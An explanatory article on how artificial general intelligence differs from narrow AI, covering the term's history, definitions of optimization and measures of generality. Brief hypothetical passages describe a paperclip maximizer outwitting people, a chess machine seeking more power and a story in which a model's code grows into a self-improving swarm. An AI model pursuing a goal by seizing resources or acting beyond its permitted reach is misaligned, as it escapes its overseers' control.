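# Artificial General Intelligence and Narrow Optimizers: Whether One System Can Be Both, and How Generality Is Defined

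## What general and narrow AI mean, and where the terms come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of problems, usually judged against human abilities. Narrow AI can handle only one task or a few related ones, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers disagree about how wide AGI's range has to be, and whether to define it by the skills a system already has or by those it could learn.

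Most machines are easy to classify as general or narrow AI. The "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical machine best known from an argument about the dangers of AI, is harder to classify. Its only goal is to increase the number of paperclips, but it outwits everyone in pursuing that goal, whether it is haggling with suppliers, designing its own factories or winning lawsuits. People who classify it by its goal will call it narrow, while those who classify it by its abilities will call it general.

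An *agent* is a system that takes in information and acts on it. Its *environment* is whatever it can observe and affect. For a chess program, that is a board and an opponent; for the paperclip machine, it is metal, markets and people. A *task* is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as winning a game or translating a page. A *goal* is the outcome an agent works toward. A single goal can require many tasks, as making paperclips requires mining, shipping and bookkeeping.

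Most current AI systems get their abilities through *training*. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the system, over many examples or trials, so that its outputs score better on some measure. For a *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the basic measure is how well it predicts the next word of a text (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, 2026).

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another or with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. It also recommends keeping the test items private, because a good score is poor evidence of general intelligence if the system has already seen the answers.

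### How AI research came to need the distinction

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the founders of AI research in the 1950s and 60s mostly wanted machines with humanlike general intelligence.

The General Problem Solver, an early program, was meant to be general, as its name suggests. It took a goal, such as solving a puzzle, and broke it into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field's projects, Pennachin and Goertzel argue that these were not really general problems, because solving them involved no learning. They think a mind probably needs something like the program's basic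 method, but that its rigidity limited the kinds of problem it could solve.

Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), recounts that mainstream AI turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 80s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Some of these systems did extremely well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could do nothing else of interest. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the popularity of "AGI" as a reaction to such projects. Some researchers felt their colleagues were putting too much effort into single tasks and had lost sight of broadly capable machines.

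The specialists replied that solving narrow subproblems one at a time brings the whole problem closer. Pennachin and Goertzel accept this only in part. They argue that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system, so progress on the parts may not add up to progress on the whole. That seems plausible, but they support it with little more than a general appeal to cognitive theory and practical experience. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, points out in the Scientific American article that many of the narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. She also heard the new term as "a pejorative", since it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was doing frivolous work.

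### Two coinages of "AGI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the military balance between rival powers. He used the term for AI systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can serve at almost any point in industrial or military work "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

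Gubrud's test is whether a machine can replace people at work, with examples ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was. Gubrud also held that such systems need not be conscious or have any competence that their application does not require.

The term in use today comes from a second, independent coinage. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that this title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel,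 in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, puts it at "2002 or so". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. Goertzel and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), came out in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, so citations use both years.

Burnell and colleagues quote the book's definition, under which AGI systems have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Unlike Gubrud's definition, which is about filling human jobs, this one emphasizes coping with problems that are new to the system and does not mention human beings. It also doesn't specify how many goals a system must have, so the paperclip machine seems to meet it, unless "autonomous self-control" includes the power to revise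 one's own goals, which the wording leaves open.

A small research community formed around the book. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and yearly conferences began in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many AI researchers turned out to have held such ambitions secretly, for fear of their reputations. The conferences were deliberately neutral about methods, and the participants never agreed on a definition either.

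Wang sorts the meanings that people have given to "general" into four:

- The system can solve all problems. Critics have attributed this aim to the field, but Wang knows of no AGI project that has adopted it.
- It can solve every problem that humans can solve. This is the most intuitive and widely accepted reading, though critics object that it makes people the measure of intelligence.
- It can solve every problem that any computer could solve. This reading is mathematically exact and unrealistic.
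- It can try to solve any problem it can represent, with no promise of success. Wang grants that this one is vague.

In 2007, Wang and Goertzel wrote that a general system needs "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". By this standard, generality depends on what a system could learn to do, so a test of its present skills would not show whether it is general.

Goertzel liked the term partly because it echoes the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Many psychologists doubt that the tests measure any such ability. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in the Scientific American article and denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". Gopnik argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but are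 bad at long-term planning.

AGI researchers concede much of this. Pennachin and Goertzel write that human intelligence is "not all that general". Most people, for instance, estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Goertzel accepts that no real system will ever be totally general and claims only that some are more general than others. On that view, "general" is a relative term like "tall", so anyone who uses it in an argument has to give a standard of comparison.

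### What makes a system narrow

"Narrow AI" has historically been used as the opposite of AGI. Pennachin and Goertzel apply the term to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. It does not imply poor performance, and they grant that some of these programs are extremely successful.

Goertzel's 2023 paper describes a narrow system as one whose intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks. Such a system cannot carry what it has learned into very different contexts or interpret its task in light of the wider world. In practice, if the context or the required behaviour changes slightly, a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it performs as well as it did. For example, a conventional chess program would need new code to play on a board with a ninth column, while a good human player would manage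 passably within an hour.

The paperclip machine adapts without help when its circumstances change, as a general system should, for example during a steel strike or after a new tax on wire. If its owners want staples instead, it goes on making paperclips until somebody changes its goal. This might seem to fail the test, because Goertzel expects general intelligences to adapt to changes "in their goals or circumstances", but the criterion is whether a system needs human help to *retain its level of intelligence*. If everything the machine knows about steel, shipping and contracts carries over to staples, changing its goal did not make it more competent. Read that way, the criterion counts against narrow abilities but has little bearing on narrow goals.

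Researchers also disagree about whether narrow and general AI are sharply distinct. In 2014 Goertzel gave the name "core AGI hypothesis" to the view that building broad systems is qualitatively different from building narrow ones. Most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked from some version of it, but Goertzel reports nothing like a consensus in AI research at large.

Language models made the disagreement explicit. Goertzel judged the models of mid-2023 to be narrow, though with a scope that was broad compared to any individual human mind, and proposed calling them "closed-scope" instead. In the same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, arguing that such models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The dispute is partly factual, about how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training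 material, and partly about whether a fixed range of tasks can be too wide to call "narrow".

### Minds and levels of performance

Two other distinctions often get mixed up with this one. The first is between "strong" and "weak" AI, which the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" (Searle's words, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*) and literally understands things. Weak AI treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

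Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI is about whether a machine has a mind, not how many kinds of task it can do. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough for understanding, a machine could do every job in the economy without understanding any of them. A conscious chess program that could only play chess would have a mind but still be narrow.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, and paired it with "narrow AI". Goertzel objected that this usage conflicted with Searle's, and that the natural opposite of "strong", "weak", is an odd word for a system like Deep Blue, which plays chess well. Reference pages still mix these terms. For example, TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?* treats "narrow AI" and "weak AI" as synonyms.

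AGI researchers have not always kept general intelligence separate from consciousness. Pennachin and Goertzel describe the AGI they hope to build as having its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", whereas Gubrud had explicitly set consciousness aside. Gubrud's approach makes the paperclip question easier to handle, because we can find out what the machine can do without knowing whether it feels anything.

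The second distinction is whether a system performs below, at or above the human level. Musser treats this as separate from generality. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while Musser considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate.

Some terms combine the two dimensions, level of ability and breadth. Bostrom (1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or something conscious.

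Goertzel prefers the term "human-capable" to "human-level AGI". Computers already far exceed people at arithmetic and algebra, so a machine that matched people at everything else would be vastly superhuman in those areas. "Human-capable" means at least as good as people in each major respect, with no upper limit.

In the description of the paperclip machine, "outwits everyone" refers to how capable the machine is, not to the range of tasks it can do. The phrase would fit a machine that only bent wire better than any engineer alive, which would be as narrow as a calculator. It would also fit one that beat lawyers at law and chemists at chemistry whenever that helped it make paperclips, which most of the definitions above would count as general.

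## What an optimizer is, and three ways it can be narrow

An *optimizer* is, roughly, a system that searches for outcomes that rank high on some objective and brings them about. The objective might be the number of paperclips in the world or the chance of winning a game. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, says in *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". The main proposals differ in whether they examine the quality of the result, how the system responds to disturbance, or the computation inside it.

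### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, offered a way to measure results. As Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Measuring Optimization Power*, we rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and work out what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the more optimization has taken place. Since the shares are often minute, Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

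optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose the paperclip machine can lay out its factory in 1,048,576 (2^20) ways. If it finds the single best layout, its optimization power is 20 bits. If its layout only just makes the top quarter, the figure is 2 bits.

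Counting works when the outcomes are finite in number and equally likely. Otherwise the share becomes the probability of doing this well by default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, therefore assumes a "default distribution", a set of beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The result depends heavily on which default is chosen. If a player making random moves would win a certain chess game once in 1,000 tries, winning it counts as about 10 bits of optimization. If the default is a club player who would win it half the time, the win counts as 1 bit. One commenter on the review called finding the right default "the entire problem, basically", which seems fair.

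Bits counted over chess positions cannot be compared with bits counted over states of the world. John Tromp estimates in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so if we count every position equally, no result on the board can score more than about 148 bits. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. Measured in bits alone, reaching the best possible chess position would be a far greater feat than saving the world. A child could score higher than both, at 200 bits, by laying 200 coins in a row, all heads up.

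Even within chess, the score depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we list only win, draw and loss, and weight them equally, every win scores 1.6 bits, however brilliant the play. We can use the measure to rank two players of the same game if we keep the list of outcomes and the default the same, but not to determine whether a chess program is a stronger optimizer than a paperclip company.

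Yudkowsky's post defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and in replies to comments on it he declined to equate intelligence with bits of optimization power "in an arbitrary domain". His definition requires breadth and efficient use of resources as well as optimization power, so a powerful optimizer may or may not be general.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, and that keeps moving toward the same targets when disturbed. The system includes both the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it works on.

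One of Flint's examples of an optimizer is a short program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Another is a team of builders with a blueprint, who will put the walls back up if somebody removes them overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizer, because moving one changes where they come to rest. Neither is a bottle cap, because although it keeps water in the bottle, water that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

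The definition covers even a ball rolling into a valley and a tree, which can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down, although no part of the tree has a plan. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. For example, a barrier will stop a ball rolling downhill on its own, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over.

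This is a better way to judge breadth than bits are. A chess program can respond to any legal move its opponent makes, but a power cut would stop it. The paperclip machine would prepare for a power cut by buying a generator.

Flint also considers how easily a system's target can change, which he calls *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill instead, but no change that small would redirect a ball rolling on its own. Switching the paperclip machine to staples would be a change of this kind.

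### Search at run time and search in training

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because although somebody searched through possible designs for one that would hold water well, the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper had chosen a very mechanistic definition.

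The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the system is an optimizer. Training always searches for settings of a network's internal numbers that score well, but the trained network may or may not search when it runs. If it does, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below", and they call the training process the *base optimizer*. By their definition a plant is not an optimizer, because it only carries out routines that evolution selected, whereas Flint would count a tree as an optimizing system.

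Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when run-time search pays. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimization in total and has to prepare a system for *N* kinds of case, each needing a completely different response. Giving the system the ability to do *x* bits of search whenever it runs uses up *f(x)* of the training budget. The optimization available for each case is then:

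(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and building the ability to do 50 bits of search uses 400 of them. With two kinds of case, each gets 500 bits without search and 350 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without search and 56 with it. With *N* kinds, another bit of run-time search is worth adding as long as it uses fewer than *N* bits of *P*.

The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the model helps explain why chess programs search. A domain can be narrow in subject matter and still contain an enormous variety of cases. Almost every chess game, for example, soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before.

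AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses both kinds of search. Training produces a network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search written by programmers then uses the network to explore possible continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament in which AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 2470 with its tree search, 1992 when it relied only on its estimates of who was winning, and 1777 when it relied only on its suggested moves. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 2470 should take about 98% of the points against one rated 1777.

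A program can play chess well without looking ahead. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches ahead. Without searching, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament, it was rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained on. The network still scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, so it arguably meets a minimal reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

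Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network able to play chess well would need to learn something like a tree search internally. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's design, now provides some evidence for this. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the part of Leela that proposes moves, without its external search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). In positions where Leela found a single best line, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with that activity also changed Leela's choice of move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this varies a lot with the position.

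But the look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network had the right move at an intermediate stage and then dropped it. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later stages of the network were biased towards safer moves. When the researchers counteracted that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This complicates a definition based on internal search, because a system can contain a search that does not determine its output. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

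AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a harder case still. The first version was clearly an optimizer when it ran. According to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, the program used its network's predictions to build a formula for scoring candidate shapes, then improved a shape step by step until it scored well. The second version, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, outputs the positions of the atoms directly, feeding its predictions back through the network several times to refine them. It runs an explicit optimization only at the end, to fix physically impossible details, and this step does not make the prediction more accurate.

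The network may still be doing something similar internally. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave AlphaFold 2 candidate shapes for proteins but withheld the data on related proteins that it normally depends on. A score based mainly on AlphaFold's own confidence had an average correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, compared with 0.831 for a leading specialised program. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold has learned a kind of objective, a function whose best value lies near the protein's real shape. They also suggest that its later stages act as an "unrolled optimizer" that moves toward that point. The ranking experiment is good evidence for the learned objective but much weaker evidence for a search.

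Whether AlphaFold is an optimizer when it runs depends on the definition. It would score high on Yudkowsky's measure, since very few possible shapes are as close to the true one as the shape it outputs. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, we can't tell until someone establishes what the network is computing. To apply Flint's test, one could corrupt a half-finished prediction and see whether the later stages repair it.

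### Narrow in goal, in competence and in reach

People who call an optimizer "narrow" may have any of these in mind:

- **Narrow in goal:** it aims at one thing only, by whatever means.
- **Narrow in competence:** it succeeds only on a small class of problems.
- **Narrow in reach:** it models and acts on only a small part of the world.

Chess programs are narrow in all of these ways at once, which is probably why the meanings are easy to confuse. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) illustrate narrowness of reach by pointing out that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like. A human player can consider things outside the game. An adult playing a small child might decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or might abandon the game because something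 more important has come up.

| System | Does it search when it runs? | Narrow in goal? | Narrow in competence? | Narrow in reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine such as Stockfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes, with a search that programmers wrote | Yes, winning the game at hand | Yes, though its training method works for several games | Yes |
| AlphaFold (second version) | Unsettled | It has one task, but arguably no goal | Yes | Yes, it outputs predictions about proteins |
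| General-purpose language model confined to customer service | It can, by writing out options and comparing them | Yes, by assignment | No | Yes in what it may do, no in what it can model |
| Human chess champion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Imagined paperclip maximizer | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The customer service entry assumes that a company has instructed a general-purpose model to discuss only orders and refunds. The model can still write a sonnet or explain a tax form, even if it declines to. A small model trained only on refund requests would also be narrow in competence, though customers might not notice the difference until they asked about something else.

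All the definitions of AGI in the previous section require a wide range of competence, either in what a system can do or in what it could learn to do. A system with narrow competence therefore cannot be an AGI by definition, as long as "narrow" and "general" refer to the same kind of competence. Wang and Goertzel's standard is based on potential, so a general learner that had only encountered chess would count as general despite its narrow skills.

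By contrast, an AGI with a single narrow goal, such as making paperclips, is not a contradiction in terms, unless "autonomous self-control" rules it out. Such a system might still be impossible, as a perpetual-motion machine is, but showing that would take an argument about how minds work. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, while Müller and Cannon doubt that this is true of general intelligence. A narrow goal might also require broad abilities. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, for example, imagined a chess machine that looks for more electricity and computing power to play better.

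A system's reach can be limited in what it can model or in what it can do, and only the first kind of limit also makes it narrow in competence. A program that can represent only a chessboard can't be good at law, at least until someone extends what it can represent. But a lawyer in solitary confinement still knows the law, and an AGI that could act only by moving chess pieces would still be an AGI.

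The remaining question there is how well such limits hold. In the short story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, someone asks a language model, which has no goals of its own, for a better way to get a lot of paperclips. It replies with a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, have it write code for each one, and run the code. The model is only answering a question, but together with the program it would be an optimizer with access to whatever the computer can reach. In the story, the program then grows into a self-improving swarm. That part is pure speculation, but the first step needs only a model that can write working code and a person willing to run it.

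## Generality as success in any environment and as speed of learning

The early definitions of AGI require a wide range of competence but give no way to measure how wide a system's range is. Researchers have since proposed measures that do not depend on a list of human abilities. One adds up a system's success in every environment that a computer could simulate. Another measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

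### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", developed the environment-based measure with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. After comparing many existing definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and then turned this definition into a formula.

In their setup, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar if it is correct. The agent should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

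The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(π), is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
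- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so the formula weights them by simplicity, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The weights are meant to favour agents that expect the simpler pattern.

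*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights need a good justification because they can determine which of two agents scores higher.

### How a specialist can outscore a generalist

Suppose only four environments matter. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.3 in each.

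| Complexity of the environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.25** | **about 0.14** |

The specialist wins, although it is useless in three of the four environments. Universal intelligence is a weighted total of success, and doing well in many environments is only one way to get a high total. If the specialist earned its full reward in the 3-bit environment instead of the 2-bit one, it would score only 0.125 and lose.

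Real specialists usually work in much more complicated environments. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score very low, because describing chess takes many bits and Deep Blue can do nothing else. If the description took 1,000 bits, an illustrative figure, perfect play would add just 2^(−1000) to the total. They compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. This learner would outscore Deep Blue because it can pick up simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

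Most people would want that ranking, but it depends on chess being complicated as well as on Deep Blue being narrow. Under the same weighting, breadth across complicated environments counts for little. If a thousand professions each took 1,000 bits to describe, mastering all of them would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Such an agent would presumably handle simple environments too, and its score would come almost entirely from those.

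Under Legg and Hutter's formula, every agent has the same fixed goal in a narrow sense, which is to get as much reward as possible. The environment defines the more specific goal through the rewards it gives, because Legg and Hutter did not want to limit each agent to one built-in goal. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, has the fixed goal of maximizing reward. It weighs every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

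The imagined paperclip maximizer might score badly, however capable it was. In an environment that rewarded it for making staples, it would earn little unless the reward helped it make paperclips. Its low score would reflect its goal rather than its abilities. To measure those abilities, we would have to give the same machinery a different goal, or find environments where making paperclips also earned reward.

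### The choice of reference machine

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing the agent in a large sample of environments, each a randomly generated program. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) found that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

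A more basic difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore have to assume a *reference machine*, an idealised computer on which all the programs run. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, since each machine can simulate the other. But K is in the exponent, so reducing it by 10 bits multiplies an environment's weight by 1,024, which would be more than enough to reverse the result in the table above.

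Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They proved that any policy a computer can follow, even "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

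They choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one peculiar environment. That environment provides the usual rewards as long as the agent follows the favoured policy, and no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They can also make AIXI score poorly. If AIXI was designed for one machine, they choose another that puts most of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward.

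Leike and Hutter describe these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. One attempt they discuss tried to rank machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but failed because no stable ranking of this kind exists. They conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". People who agree on a machine can still use the formula to compare agents, but it isn't the absolute scale that its name suggests.

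### Separating generality from capability

An agent that does a few things very well can have the same total score as one that does many things fairly well. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) therefore measure capability and generality separately. They plot the share of tasks that an agent gets right at each level of difficulty. *Capability* is the area under this curve. *Generality* is high if the agent solves nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and almost none beyond it.

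If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, the definitions are:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three agents each solve half of the tasks:

| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
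| Half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| None up to difficulty 5, all those above | 5 | about 7.1 | about 0.14 |

An assistant that could do every simple task but no hard ones would be completely general by this measure, though not very capable. A savant would show the opposite pattern, solving some very hard problems but failing at easy ones outside its speciality.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found both patterns in real data. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer systems continued series of letters. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series based on such progressions but missed easy series of other kinds. In another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

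High capability did not usually come at the cost of generality. Only one of 13 comparisons involving people, other animals and machines showed a marked negative correlation between capability and generality (−0.32). The correlation was 0.03 among 496 people solving mazes. It was 0.92 among people, macaques and neural networks recognising objects in distorted images, but the researchers warn that the design of the image experiment may have produced the link.

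These results depend on how we measure difficulty. The correlation of −0.32 came from a comparison of 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into species. The researchers had rated a flower as hard to classify if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. When they measured difficulty by the depth of a decision tree instead, the correlation became 0.11, and a different program was the most general. So although the metric needs no reference machine, someone still has to choose a scale of difficulty.

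The choice of tasks also matters. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to programs in two computer chess championships, using each opponent's final score as the level of difficulty. A program that beat everyone below it and lost to everyone above it would be completely general in this sense, although it could only play chess. To test whether a system is an AGI, we would need a much wider set of tasks, and we cannot use the metric to choose them.

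### Intelligence as efficient learning

A developer can raise a system's score on almost any known task by building in more knowledge or providing more training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this is why decades of progress on particular skills have told us little about general intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the formula is:

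intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The value of a task reflects how much we care about it, and skill is how well the system performs after learning. The other three quantities come from comparing lengths of programs, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. *Priors* are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts learning. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning, as a proportion of the solution's length. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing when we combine what was built into the system with the shortest program that handles its training examples.

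For example, suppose two learners reach full skill at a task with a value of 1. Each begins with priors of 0.1 and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. A program whose designers have built in the whole solution has priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

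This is why Chollet says that "high skill is not high intelligence". A superb chess program that cannot learn anything else is the product of an intelligent process, which may have been its programmers' thinking or a training algorithm. For AlphaZero, the candidate for intelligence is the method that learned chess, shogi and Go, and the finished chess network is only what Chollet calls a "skill program". The method can be general to some degree even if every program it produces is narrow. It would score lower on Chollet's measure because it needs an enormous number of practice games.

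Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's ambition to measure all intelligence on one scale. No method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem (the "no free lunch" theorem), so a measure has to begin with a chosen range of tasks. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions.

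For AI, Chollet proposes using the range of tasks that matter to people, because he considers it the only range we can meaningfully assess. The formula contains no list of mental abilities, but it still depends on people through the choice of tasks. Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree and says other definitions may be valid for other purposes.

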